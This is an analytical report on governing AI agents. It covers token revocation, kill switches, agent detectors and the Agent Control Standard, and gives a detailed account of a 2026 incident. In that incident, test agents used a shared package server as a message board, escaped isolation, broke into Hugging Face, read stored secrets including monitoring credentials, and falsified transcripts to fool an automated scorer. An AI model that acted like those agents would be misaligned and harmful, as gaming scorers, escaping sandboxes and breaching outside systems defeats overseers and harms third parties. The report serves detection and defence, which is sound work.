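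Actions already under way can also continue. The model's last reply may have requested three changes to supplier records, and the program around the model can make all three before it needs to call the model again. Earlier work may take effect later, for example if the agent has scheduled a payment for Friday. Canale and Soulis point out that agents can write scripts, schedule tasks and start MCP servers, all of which can keep running after the agent has stopped.

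The agent's credentials for other systems still work too. The invoice agent's program can sign in to the purchasing system with its service account whether or not a model is available. That may not matter if the problem was a mistake by the model, because the program will probably stop when its next model call fails. But an intruder who has copied the credentials can use them without the agent's model.

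### Why revocation can take an hour or more

Revoking an agent's credentials covers more than blocking its model calls, but it may not take effect at once. Many access tokens are self-contained, so the mail service checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time, then accepts the token without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. If an administrator withdraws the invoice agent's grant at 10:05 and its current access token expires at 11:00, the agent may be able to read mail for another 55 minutes.

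By default, Microsoft's identity platform gives each access token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. Google Cloud's access tokens for service accounts normally last up to an hour, and an administrator can allow up to 12 hours. If the agent gets a new token only when the old one expires, and the revocation comes at a random moment, the average delay before the revocation takes effect is half the token's lifetime. That is about 38 minutes for Microsoft's average lifetime of 75 minutes, or six hours for a 12-hour token.

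A service can avoid the delay by checking the token with the issuer at every request. This adds a little time to each request and makes the service depend on the issuer being available. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation instead notifies participating services of certain events, such as a user's account being disabled. The notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, and services that don't participate still accept the token until it expires.

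Access tokens with shorter lifetimes let any organisation cut off an agent sooner. A five-minute token expires at most five minutes after the organisation revokes the agent's access, but the agent has to renew it 12 times an hour and will soon stop working if the issuer fails.

API keys are often easier to revoke because the provider looks up the key when it receives a request. But other programs may use the same key. Revoking the one at Improvado would have affected 161 scripts.

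Sub-agents can extend the delay because revoking the invoice agent's refresh token doesn't cancel access tokens that other agents already hold. Suppose the invoice agent gets a separate one-hour access token for a helper at 10:04, a minute before the administrator revokes the invoice agent's access. If the service doesn't check for revocation, the helper can continue until 11:04.

The kill switch may also fail to stop the helper. The outermost "act" claim in the helper's access token names the helper, so a kill switch that checks whether the "sub" inside that claim is "invoice-agent" would let the helper's model calls through. The organisation would have to quarantine the helper separately or use a rule that checks the whole chain of delegation.

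### Whether to block or inform

Agent Detector, from Canale and Soulis, informs users instead of blocking agents. Its notice lists the AI tools it has detected, marks the ones the organisation has approved, links to the policy and gives a contact address. The user has to tick a box to dismiss the notice, which returns after every scan while an unapproved agent remains. Microsoft's discovery feature for laptops doesn't notify users, according to its deployment guidance.

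Canale and Soulis give three reasons for informing people. An organisation that blocks tools it can't see pushes people towards channels that are harder to see, such as their own devices. Most people who use unapproved agents mean well, so telling them about the policy and the approved alternatives may be enough. Companies also already have software that can block programs and websites, so a detector can pass its evidence to that software.

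The evidence for the first reason is indirect. In the 2025 survey of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. These figures show that people hide AI use, but not that blocking makes them hide it more. Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves about as much risk as the baseline policy, but that result depends on the model's assumptions about how employees respond.

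The alternative is default denial, where no program may run or account connect until someone approves it. *How to move from AI discovery to AI enforcement* (LaPorte, 2026) favours enforcement in its subtitle: "Discovery found the AI. Enforcement has to stop it."

One argument for denial is speed. Agent Detector scans once an hour, and an agent can delete a database in less time. The notice also goes to the user, not the agent, so it can't prevent harm while the user is away.

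Default denial can also block agents that nobody has detected. If the purchasing system accepts only registered accounts, it will refuse a shadow agent that tries to connect with its own unregistered account, even if every scan has missed it. The agent can still get in through a clerk's open session.

A model by Canale and Soulis of how unapproved tools multiply gives denial further support. In the model, each employee who uses an unapproved agent creates ρ tools a month, existing tools that are themselves agents create σφ more per tool, and the organisation retires a share δ. Once everyone uses such agents, and as long as δ is greater than σφ, the number of tools per employee settles at:

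ρ / (δ − σφ)

With the paper's illustrative values, this is 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10, ten times the level without agents. Finding and retiring tools raises only δ. Blocking unapproved programs and MCP servers lowers the rates at which new tools appear. Halving both would reduce the result to 0.25 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 2.5. Nobody has measured these rates in a real company, so the calculation shows only why retiring tools may not be enough.

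Denial is harder to apply on a developer's laptop, because blocking Python to stop home-made agents would also stop a lot of ordinary work. It therefore makes sense to deny by default on systems where a single action can do serious harm, such as payments and live databases, and to start with a notice on laptops. Canale and Soulis could accept most of this, since they object to blocking by the detector, not to blocking in general.

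### What a detector should not read

A program that looks for agents on laptops also monitors employees. Canale and Soulis designed theirs to identify only which agent someone is using. It does not read prompts or files. If a program's settings contain an API key, it records that a key exists but not the key itself. It keeps only the host name of a web address that redirects model calls.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that even these limited hourly records add up to a timeline of when each employee works with an agent. An organisation therefore has to decide how long to keep the records and who may search them.

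Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company would typically justify this monitoring by its legitimate interest in securing its systems. It must inform employees, collect only the data it needs, and assess the impact on employees' rights if the risk is high. Canale and Soulis think a company should assume that hourly scans of every laptop require such an assessment. Ticking the box on the notice doesn't count as consent, because employees are rarely free to refuse their employer. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before introducing tools that can monitor staff.

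The tick doesn't prove that the employee read the notice either. Any program running under the user's account can write the same log entry, presumably including the agent.

The gateway raises a harder privacy problem. A detector can recognise a coding agent from its name, but to find leaked personal data it has to examine the text of model calls, as MuleSoft's policy does. The invoice agent reads the clerk's mailbox, so its model calls may include messages from the clerk's doctor. One reasonable compromise is to have software check the text and let a reviewer open only the part it flags, with a record of who opened it. This would still be more intrusive than listing the agents, so an organisation should be able to explain which harm justifies it.

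### The Agent Control Standard

A quarantine starts after an agent has done something suspicious. The Agent Control Standard is a proposed common way for security software to check each action before the agent takes it. Its developers published version 0.1.0 under an open-source licence on 27 May 2026, and in September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that the developers had donated the standard to the project.

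The Agent Control Standard relies on hooks, points at which an agent's platform pauses for a decision. According to its launch announcement, a hook fires when an agent receives input, moves from planning to execution, calls a tool, runs code, stores a memory or starts a sub-agent. The platform sends the details to a separate program called a Guardian Agent, which can allow the action, block it or allow it in a modified form. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) lists two more possible replies, asking about the action and deferring it.

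In an example from OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, apparently an earlier version of the same design, an agent requests every field of every customer record from a database. The guardian rewrites the request to return only the identifiers and names of 100 customers, and adds a reason. For the invoice agent, a guardian could allow address corrections but refuse changes to bank details, even though the agent's account permits both.

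The standard has two other parts besides hooks. One is a common format for recording what an agent did, so that existing security software can read the records. The other is an inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources that updates while the agent runs. According to Fogel, a platform can implement a small required core and add other features later.

Fogel argues that a stop button has to follow an agent's identity as it moves between products and starts sub-agents. A hook that fires when a sub-agent starts could help prevent sub-agents from escaping the kill switch, because the guardian would learn about each one before it began work. This approach is still mostly a design. A roadmap in a copy of the Agent Control Standard's repository schedules a sample Guardian Agent for version 1. Version 3 would add extensions that let MCP, and a similar protocol for communication between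 agents, deny or modify actions.

The people behind the standard have a commercial interest in it. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor, and the two coordinators named at the launch both work for Zenity, another company that sells security for agents. Microsoft, which has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials (ACS), also argues for checks at the moment of action, because a credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

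A guardian can stop the first harmful action, which a quarantine after the event can't do. But it has to recognise that the action is harmful, and it receives nothing from an agent whose platform has no hooks. The clerk's home-made script would have hooks only if the clerk had added them.

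## How the rogue-agent incidents of 2026 were detected

In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This attack seems to be the best documented of the year's incidents, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers each published an account of it. Other incidents that year involved a test of Google's Gemini in May, an OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare portal in June, agents that breached three organisations in Anthropic's tests, and an OpenAI training run on 20 September.

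### An unplanned message board

The attack began during ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own isolated environment without direct internet access. But the agents all got software packages from the same server, Artifactory. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another on it and exploit its flaws to reach the internet.

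The best count of the agents involved comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most apparently never used the board.

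About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had decided that their tasks were impossible and hoped to trick the scorer into passing them anyway. Early accounts said instead that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Under either explanation, the agents were rogue by the scope criterion.

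### Warnings in May, June and early July

OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack. An agent left the first message on the server on 12 May, asking for a file that was missing from its task. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report doesn't explain how the team noticed, or describe any response.

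The second warning was much more specific. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks machines on a network for services it can connect to. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

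The report gives no reason for that advice, but ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so the staff may have thought a port sweep was part of the job. If so, they had a good record of what the agents were doing but misjudged whether the agents were meant to do it.

The third warning was an outage late on 4 July, when the agents used the server so heavily that it failed. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found that someone had created an unauthorised user account and changed the server's configuration. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version into service on 6 July. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the server's developer, JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

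These repairs closed particular routes but did not change the agents' behaviour. Less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again, and they set up a new message board the same day. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of incident response had not understood the significance of the earlier messages.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the July attack. The research model had trained while the first message board and the internet connection were available, and OpenAI thinks this training had rewarded similar behaviour. Ending one test would not have undone that, but it might have led OpenAI to examine the agents' behaviour before starting the next tests.

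### What Hugging Face noticed

The agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command on one of its servers that afternoon, and went from controlling one part of a server to administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes the company's estimate that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

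Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a language model helped find the intrusion. The company's detection system uses a model to sort security signals, and several related signals together revealed the attack.

Later accounts are less flattering. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the fuller report that Hugging Face released on 27 July. Several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but the system gave the alerts too low a priority, and nobody put them together in time. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* gives a somewhat different account of the same failure, in which the software that links related alerts detected the attack but didn't get the staff's attention.

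According to all the accounts, Hugging Face had useful evidence before it acted. Kaspersky, which sells security products, adds that Hugging Face's defences had blocked many of the agents' attempts over several days, but that nobody followed them up. Security software often logs a blocked attempt as routine because the defence worked. But an agent can keep trying with little effort until one attempt succeeds, so a run of blocked attempts may be the best early warning.

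Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, including some from before they entered its systems. About 44% took place on Saturday 11 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so an alert based on the number of failures could have detected the activity. Kaspersky suggests raising an alert when errors rise well above their usual rate.

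Kaspersky also recommends an alert for credentials used from an unexpected location. The agents took credentials that belonged to an internal Hugging Face machine and used them from outside. The alert doesn't require judging intent, and it should produce few false alarms because there is rarely a good reason to use an internal machine's credentials elsewhere.

Hugging Face used AI again to reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. It now advises other organisations to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident.

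### How OpenAI found its own agents

Hugging Face knew on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose agents they were or which model they used. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July.

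At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the decisive alert, which flagged unusual identity-related requests from accounts associated with the package server. At first, nothing connected these requests to Hugging Face. The agents involved that day were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and some ran on a different model from the one that carried out most of the July attack.

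Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but the theft shows why an operator can't assume its monitoring is safe from its own agents.

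On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two after finding that its attacker had taken them. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this the next day.

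OpenAI had records of the agents' work and reasoning, while Hugging Face had records of the attack. An exchange of stolen credentials linked the two sets of records. OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what had happened if the agents hadn't kept the credentials in a file.

On 28 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had used four accounts on four public services and that it would notify the owners. This suggests that at least some of the services had not detected the agents on their own.

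### The detection delays

The table gives the main events in UTC. An empty cell means that the published accounts don't supply the information.

| What happened | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents began leaving messages on the package server | 12 May | About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | |
| Agents became administrators of the server | 26 June | 5 July | OpenAI's responders | An alert after the server failed |
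| Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | | 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | A port sweep |
| Agents regained internet access after the rebuild | 8 July | | | |
| Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | Several related security signals |
| Agents attacked more of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related requests |
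| OpenAI's agents were behind the Hugging Face attack | 11 July | 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Matching stolen credentials |

The delays had different causes. OpenAI's responders took nine days to discover that agents had become administrators, and apparently noticed only because the server failed. The port sweep quickly triggered an alert and was investigated accurately, but no one decided to stop the test. Faster detection would have helped in the first case but not in the second.

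It is also somewhat unclear when people at OpenAI first saw signs of the escape. Forlini cites a Reuters report that employees began to see them over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. This is consistent with the alert on the 19th being the first sign, but someone may have noticed something on the 18th.

### What METR could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are records of what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way. Most transcripts were extremely long, often running to many millions of tokens.

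To test how complete this material was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so the researchers estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board in May and the alert on 19 July. Under OpenAI's terms, the researchers were not to assess the effectiveness of its safeguards, the quality of its investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. Their work therefore supports the account of what the agents did, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of how the company detected them.

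OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, except a general description of their terms. The researchers state that the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The researchers also admit that they had an interest in keeping companies willing to invite outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices.

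The researchers couldn't read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. Its analysis sometimes contained errors, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of an agent's actions. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless the two reports describe different logs or attempts.

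### What the usual methods would have shown

None of the published reports tests whether a registry, a search for unregistered agents or a token-use alert would have caught these agents. The judgements here are inferences from the agents' reported behaviour.

A registry alone would not have flagged the agents. OpenAI had started them on purpose and given them their tasks, so each agent's entry could have been complete and correct throughout the attack.

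Tracking identities more closely would probably have helped. The agents created new administrator accounts on the package server, and responders removed 22 of these accounts on 20 July. Comparing the server's accounts with an approved list every night should have exposed the first two on 26 or 27 June, more than a week before the outage did. The alert on 19 July also came from monitoring identities, but it was triggered by unusual use of them, not by a missing registry entry.

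Separate credentials might have made the investigation easier. Many of the agents shared one set of credentials for the package server, so investigators couldn't tell them apart by account name. OpenAI stopped issuing the shared credentials to new agents after the July outage, but agents then found a way to use the server without them.

At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that belonged to real users and to the company's own software. Hugging Face could not have registered agents it didn't know existed, but it could have watched for unusual use of its machine identities. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends this monitoring and describes exposed service credentials as central to the attack.

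A search for unregistered agents would have found little at OpenAI, where the agents were approved. It would probably have missed them at Hugging Face too. The models were running at OpenAI, so programs on Hugging Face's servers could carry out the agents' commands without connecting to a model provider. A tool that looks for a model connection and a shell would have detected only the shell.

**Alerts for unusual token use** might have drawn attention to some of the agents. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. But it had given some agents far more reasoning tokens than its public products allow, to measure the most its models could do, so high use was normal in this test. Each agent was also new, so a rule like Cloudflare's would have had no 30-day history to use.

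Token use would have been more informative together with the difficulty of the task. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An agent that had used millions of tokens on a task nobody had ever solved would have been worth checking. A lower token limit on those tasks would probably also have kept some agents off the board, but OpenAI would have learned less about what the models could do when they kept trying.

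The package server was probably the best place to look for signs of the agents' activity. By 19 July, its records for the part that agents used as their main message board contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of these belonged to messages and files that agents had exchanged. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a first inspection that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of the server. An alert that compared the entries with normal package requests would have needed no information about the agents' intentions, and might have gone off long before 700 agents joined an attack.

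Finding the board early would also have mattered because joining it changed the agents' behaviour. Of 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Checking agents one at a time could have missed how easily one agent's discovery spread to the others.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in and changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This had not happened on the Saturday of the incident.

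OpenAI's largest change is to its monitoring of models' reasoning. A second AI system reads the text in which a model works through its task, and the actions it takes, for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. Before July, OpenAI concentrated this monitoring on its staff's coding agents. It now monitors the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every case where a model has access to tools.

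Monitoring the agents' reasoning suits what they did in July. They put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, and often openly described their plans to cheat. A monitor that read only their actions could have been fooled in cases where one that read their reasoning would not have been. That advantage could disappear if future models learn to reason less openly.

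OpenAI also describes several other kinds of monitoring:

- A common minimum level of monitoring across its research systems, covering identities, network traffic and administrative changes
- More sensors on individual machines, to detect unusual activity and attempts to gain extra privileges
- Tripwires, which are decoys that no agent has a legitimate reason to touch
- Automatic tests of whether the security controls still work

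OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been by early on 10 July, when the agents were already on the internet. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident, and nobody outside the company appears to have tested it.

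The report also gives no false alarm rate. OpenAI searched millions of past runs during its investigation, and at that scale false alarms could interrupt many expensive experiments even if the rate were low.

An alert also has to change what people do. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and it now contacts someone at any hour about the most serious alerts. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, by comparison, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests.

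The new rule would have mattered even more on 27 June. The staff who investigated the port sweep saw no need to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the test running, and they already knew that it wasn't. OpenAI is still working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers an alert.

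## Governing large numbers of agents

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the July 2026 tests, far more than its staff could watch individually. Most companies have fewer, but many of the checks described so far require someone to spend time on each agent. If a company has 5,000 agents and a careful access review takes half an hour, reviewing all of them every quarter takes 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time employees. A company that doesn't assign that much staff time will do the reviews late or superficially.

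Agents depend on one another and create more agents, so reviewing them one at a time can miss a lot. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) calls the result "agent sprawl", in which departments run duplicate agents under inconsistent controls, nobody is sure who is responsible, and agents keep permissions after the job that required them ends.

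### An order that passes through three agents

Suppose a supplier bills a company for 120 chairs when the purchase order says 100. The clerk wants to know which number is right.

| Step | What happens | Who owns the agent that acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk tells the invoice agent to "sort out the difference". | |
| 2 | The invoice agent asks the purchasing agent to make the order match the invoice. | The finance manager |
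| 3 | The purchasing agent asks the supplier's sales agent about the other 20 chairs. | The head of purchasing |
| 4 | The sales agent offers to ship them for 90 euros each if the company amends the order. | The supplier |
| 5 | The purchasing agent amends the order, because it can approve changes of up to 2,000 euros. | The head of purchasing |

The order now matches the invoice, and the company has ordered 1,800 euros' worth of chairs nobody wanted, even though every agent stayed within its permissions.

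The clerk gave a vague instruction but couldn't have amended the order herself. The finance manager answers for the invoice agent, which turned a question into a request for a change. The supplier answers for what its agent said, and contract law would decide whether the company has to pay. Inside the company, the head of purchasing seems the most sensible person to answer for the order, because only the purchasing agent could commit the company's money, and its owner had let it do so at another agent's request.

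If the owner of the last agent is responsible, each action has one person who answers for it and can change the limit that allowed it. However, the head of purchasing can fairly object that the purchasing agent never received the clerk's request. The access token can name the clerk and both agents, but it doesn't include that request, so each agent would have to pass it on along with its own.

Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that organisations rarely assign responsibility explicitly when one agent delegates to another. They describe a model called ARIA, which records each delegation as a separate relationship that an auditor can verify cryptographically. In the chair example, the record would show that the invoice agent had brought in the purchasing agent. It wouldn't show that the meaning of the task had changed as the agents passed it on.

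A limit on permissions would have helped more. If the purchasing agent could take only actions permitted to both it and the clerk, it would have had to ask a buyer to approve the change. This limit works only within the company, because the supplier's agent acts under the supplier's authority. The A2A protocol, which Google published in April 2025, lets agents from different companies find one another and delegate tasks. Each agent publishes a description of what it can do and how other agents must prove their identity. Kurtz and Krawiecka say these delegations still lack a verifiable way to establish who is accountable.

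An attacker can exploit the trust between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and whose outputs other agents have come to trust. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The audit logs attribute these actions to a trusted agent, which delays detection.

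### How unapproved agents could multiply

Agents also create more things for an organisation to review. Canale and Soulis distinguish three orders of shadow IT, which is technology the IT department hasn't approved. The first is a tool that an employee adopts, such as the clerk's invoice agent. The second is whatever that agent creates, such as a nightly job that uses a model to find missing order numbers. If the job writes a new script for each unfamiliar supplier, those scripts are the third order. Canale and Soulis use the term "artifacts" for everything that agents leave behind, including scripts, automations and MCP servers.

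The full version of their growth model gives the number of unapproved artifacts from one month to the next:

X(t + 1) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(t) + ρ × A(t)

X(t) is the number of artifacts in month t, and A(t) is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. As before, each of those employees creates ρ artifacts a month, and the organisation retires a share δ, including artifacts that people abandon. A share φ of the existing artifacts can act as agents, and each of these creates σ more artifacts a month.

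Artifacts reproduce at the rate σφ. Their number grows exponentially if this rate is greater than δ and eventually settles at a ceiling if it is smaller.

In the paper's illustration, ρ is 0.5 and the reproduction rate, σφ, is 0.10. That rate would result if, for instance, one artifact in five were an agent and each agent made a new artifact every two months. If 5% of artifacts are retired each month, the existing stock grows by 5% a month even if employees create nothing more. If 15% are retired, the stock would shrink by 5% a month without employees' additions, but with them the total settles at 10 artifacts per employee, as in the earlier calculation.

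The table applies these figures to a company that starts with no artifacts and whose employees each use an unapproved agent from the first month. The paper assumes more gradual adoption.

| Months | Artifacts per employee at 5% retirement | Artifacts per employee at 15% retirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 22.3 | 7.1 |
| 36 | 47.9 | 8.4 |
| 60 | 177 | 9.5 |

After a year the two companies look similar, and either could believe it had the problem under control. Each would need to know its agents' rates of reproduction and retirement to tell which path it was on.

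The number of employees who use agents doesn't affect whether growth is exponential. If the company in the middle column persuaded nine out of ten employees to stop using unapproved agents at the start, it would have a tenth as many artifacts at every point in the table. But they would still multiply at the same rate, so the company would reach its original numbers roughly four years later. To lower the growth rate, the company has to retire more artifacts or prevent them from reproducing, for example by limiting which MCP servers agents can start.

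Maintaining the ceiling also takes a lot of work. A company with 1,000 employees and 10 artifacts for each has 10,000 artifacts, so retiring 15% a month means removing 1,500 every month. The model assumes that the company retires the same share each month, so removals rise with the stock, but a review team usually has a fixed number of hours. If people did all the retiring and could manage no more than 1,500 a month, a single burst of 500 extra artifacts would create an excess that grew by 10% a month and reached about 4,900 after two years.

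Nobody has measured the reproduction rate. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and don't claim that any organisation has passed the threshold. Their model is also linear, so the number of agents grows exponentially once reproduction exceeds retirement. In a real company, limits on computing budgets, people's attention and the number of useful tasks would eventually slow this growth.

There is better evidence that agents make software cheap to create. Canale and Soulis cite press coverage of a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a product because it could build one with coding agents. They also cite a study of 177,436 tools that agents can use, which found that the share of use going to tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. This shows that agents are acting more often, but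 not that the things they create go on to create others without a person asking. A company could estimate how often that happens in its own systems by recording whether a person or an agent created each new artifact it finds.

### What the surveys count

Published figures for unapproved AI are often alarming, but many come from companies that sell ways to find it, and few are counts of agents.

The Next Web's *Shadow AI is already inside your company* reports that 80% of the AI tools in data from Reco, which sells security for agents, operated without oversight from the IT department. Small and midsize companies had an average of 414 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees. The article doesn't give the number of companies or explain what counts as oversight. Reco's chief executive says first scans often find browser extensions and meeting tools, so many of the unapproved tools may not be agents.

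Canale and Soulis report that Snyk examined nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server. An MCP server suggests that the developer is using an agent, although their employer may have approved that agent. Snyk also estimates that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI, but this estimate is based on data from customers of its own discovery product.

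Netskope, another security company, looked specifically for agents that employees had built with software frameworks and found them running in about 5.5% of organisations, according to SC Media UK's *Why Firms Can’t Ignore Agentic AI*. The article appeared nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, so the figure probably dates from 2025 and may be out of date. It would also leave out home-made scripts that don't use a framework. The difference between this figure and the 80% shows how much results depend on whether a survey counts tools or agents, and whether it reports a share of tools or of organisations.

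Opinion surveys are even less informative about agents. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure combines suspicion with evidence and concerns generative AI in general. Ward (2026), in *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, reports a survey for Nutanix, a cloud software company, in which, unsurprisingly, 87% of executives believed that shadow AI "creates business risk."

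The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG conducted the 2025 survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% of employees admitted breaking their organisation's AI policies. The survey has a less direct commercial interest behind it, but it relied on people reporting their own use of AI tools, and employees may not know that a feature in a familiar program is an agent.

There is little data on agents without owners. The Next Web cites a report from Okta, which sells identity software, in which 78% of organisations called control of non-human identities' access a major concern, but only 10% had a strategy for governing them. These figures don't measure how many agents lack owners, since a company without a strategy might still have an owner for every agent. Reco's chief executive says his company commonly finds agents without owners at new customers, but he gives no number.

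None of these surveys counts agents that act outside their intended scope. IBM studied 600 organisations in 17 industries, all of which had suffered a breach, and found that one in five had suffered a breach involving shadow AI. Because of how the sample was chosen, the figure can't show how likely such a breach is at an ordinary company. Breaches cost $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none. Shadow AI may have caused some of the difference, but organisations with poor control of their software may also have other weaknesses that make breaches expensive.

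### Central approval, local ownership or tiers by risk

An organisation can have one central team approve every agent. It can let each department manage the agents it uses, under common rules. Or it can sort agents by how much harm they could do and review the dangerous ones more closely.

Organisations that had a choice dealt with older shadow IT in different ways. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 shadow systems, based on 35 interviews conducted in 2015 and 2016 about organisations with headquarters in Germany or Switzerland. After discovering the systems, the organisations phased out four, replaced 11, moved four to the IT department and left eight with the departments that had created them.

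The systems that organisations stopped using typically had both technical and human problems. A recycling company's system for routing trucks ran on outdated technology, and the software firm building it went bankrupt. IT departments tended to take over systems that worked well and had many users, in companies with strict IT policies. Specialised systems were more likely to stay with the departments that used them. A reinsurance company did this with its disaster simulation because the IT department lacked the knowledge to maintain it.

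For agents, this favours local ownership of specialised work. The finance department knows that large invoices now need two approvers, which a central team might not hear about for months. One of the replaced systems depended on the person who had built it, and the company involved him in building the new one. A company that discovers the clerk's invoice agent could involve the clerk in building its replacement, and would learn which suppliers send odd invoices.

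But the study is weak evidence of how many agents belong in each group, because interviewees chose cases they considered critical or revealing, and none of the systems was an AI agent. Unlike a spreadsheet, an agent can also start behaving differently when a provider updates its model.

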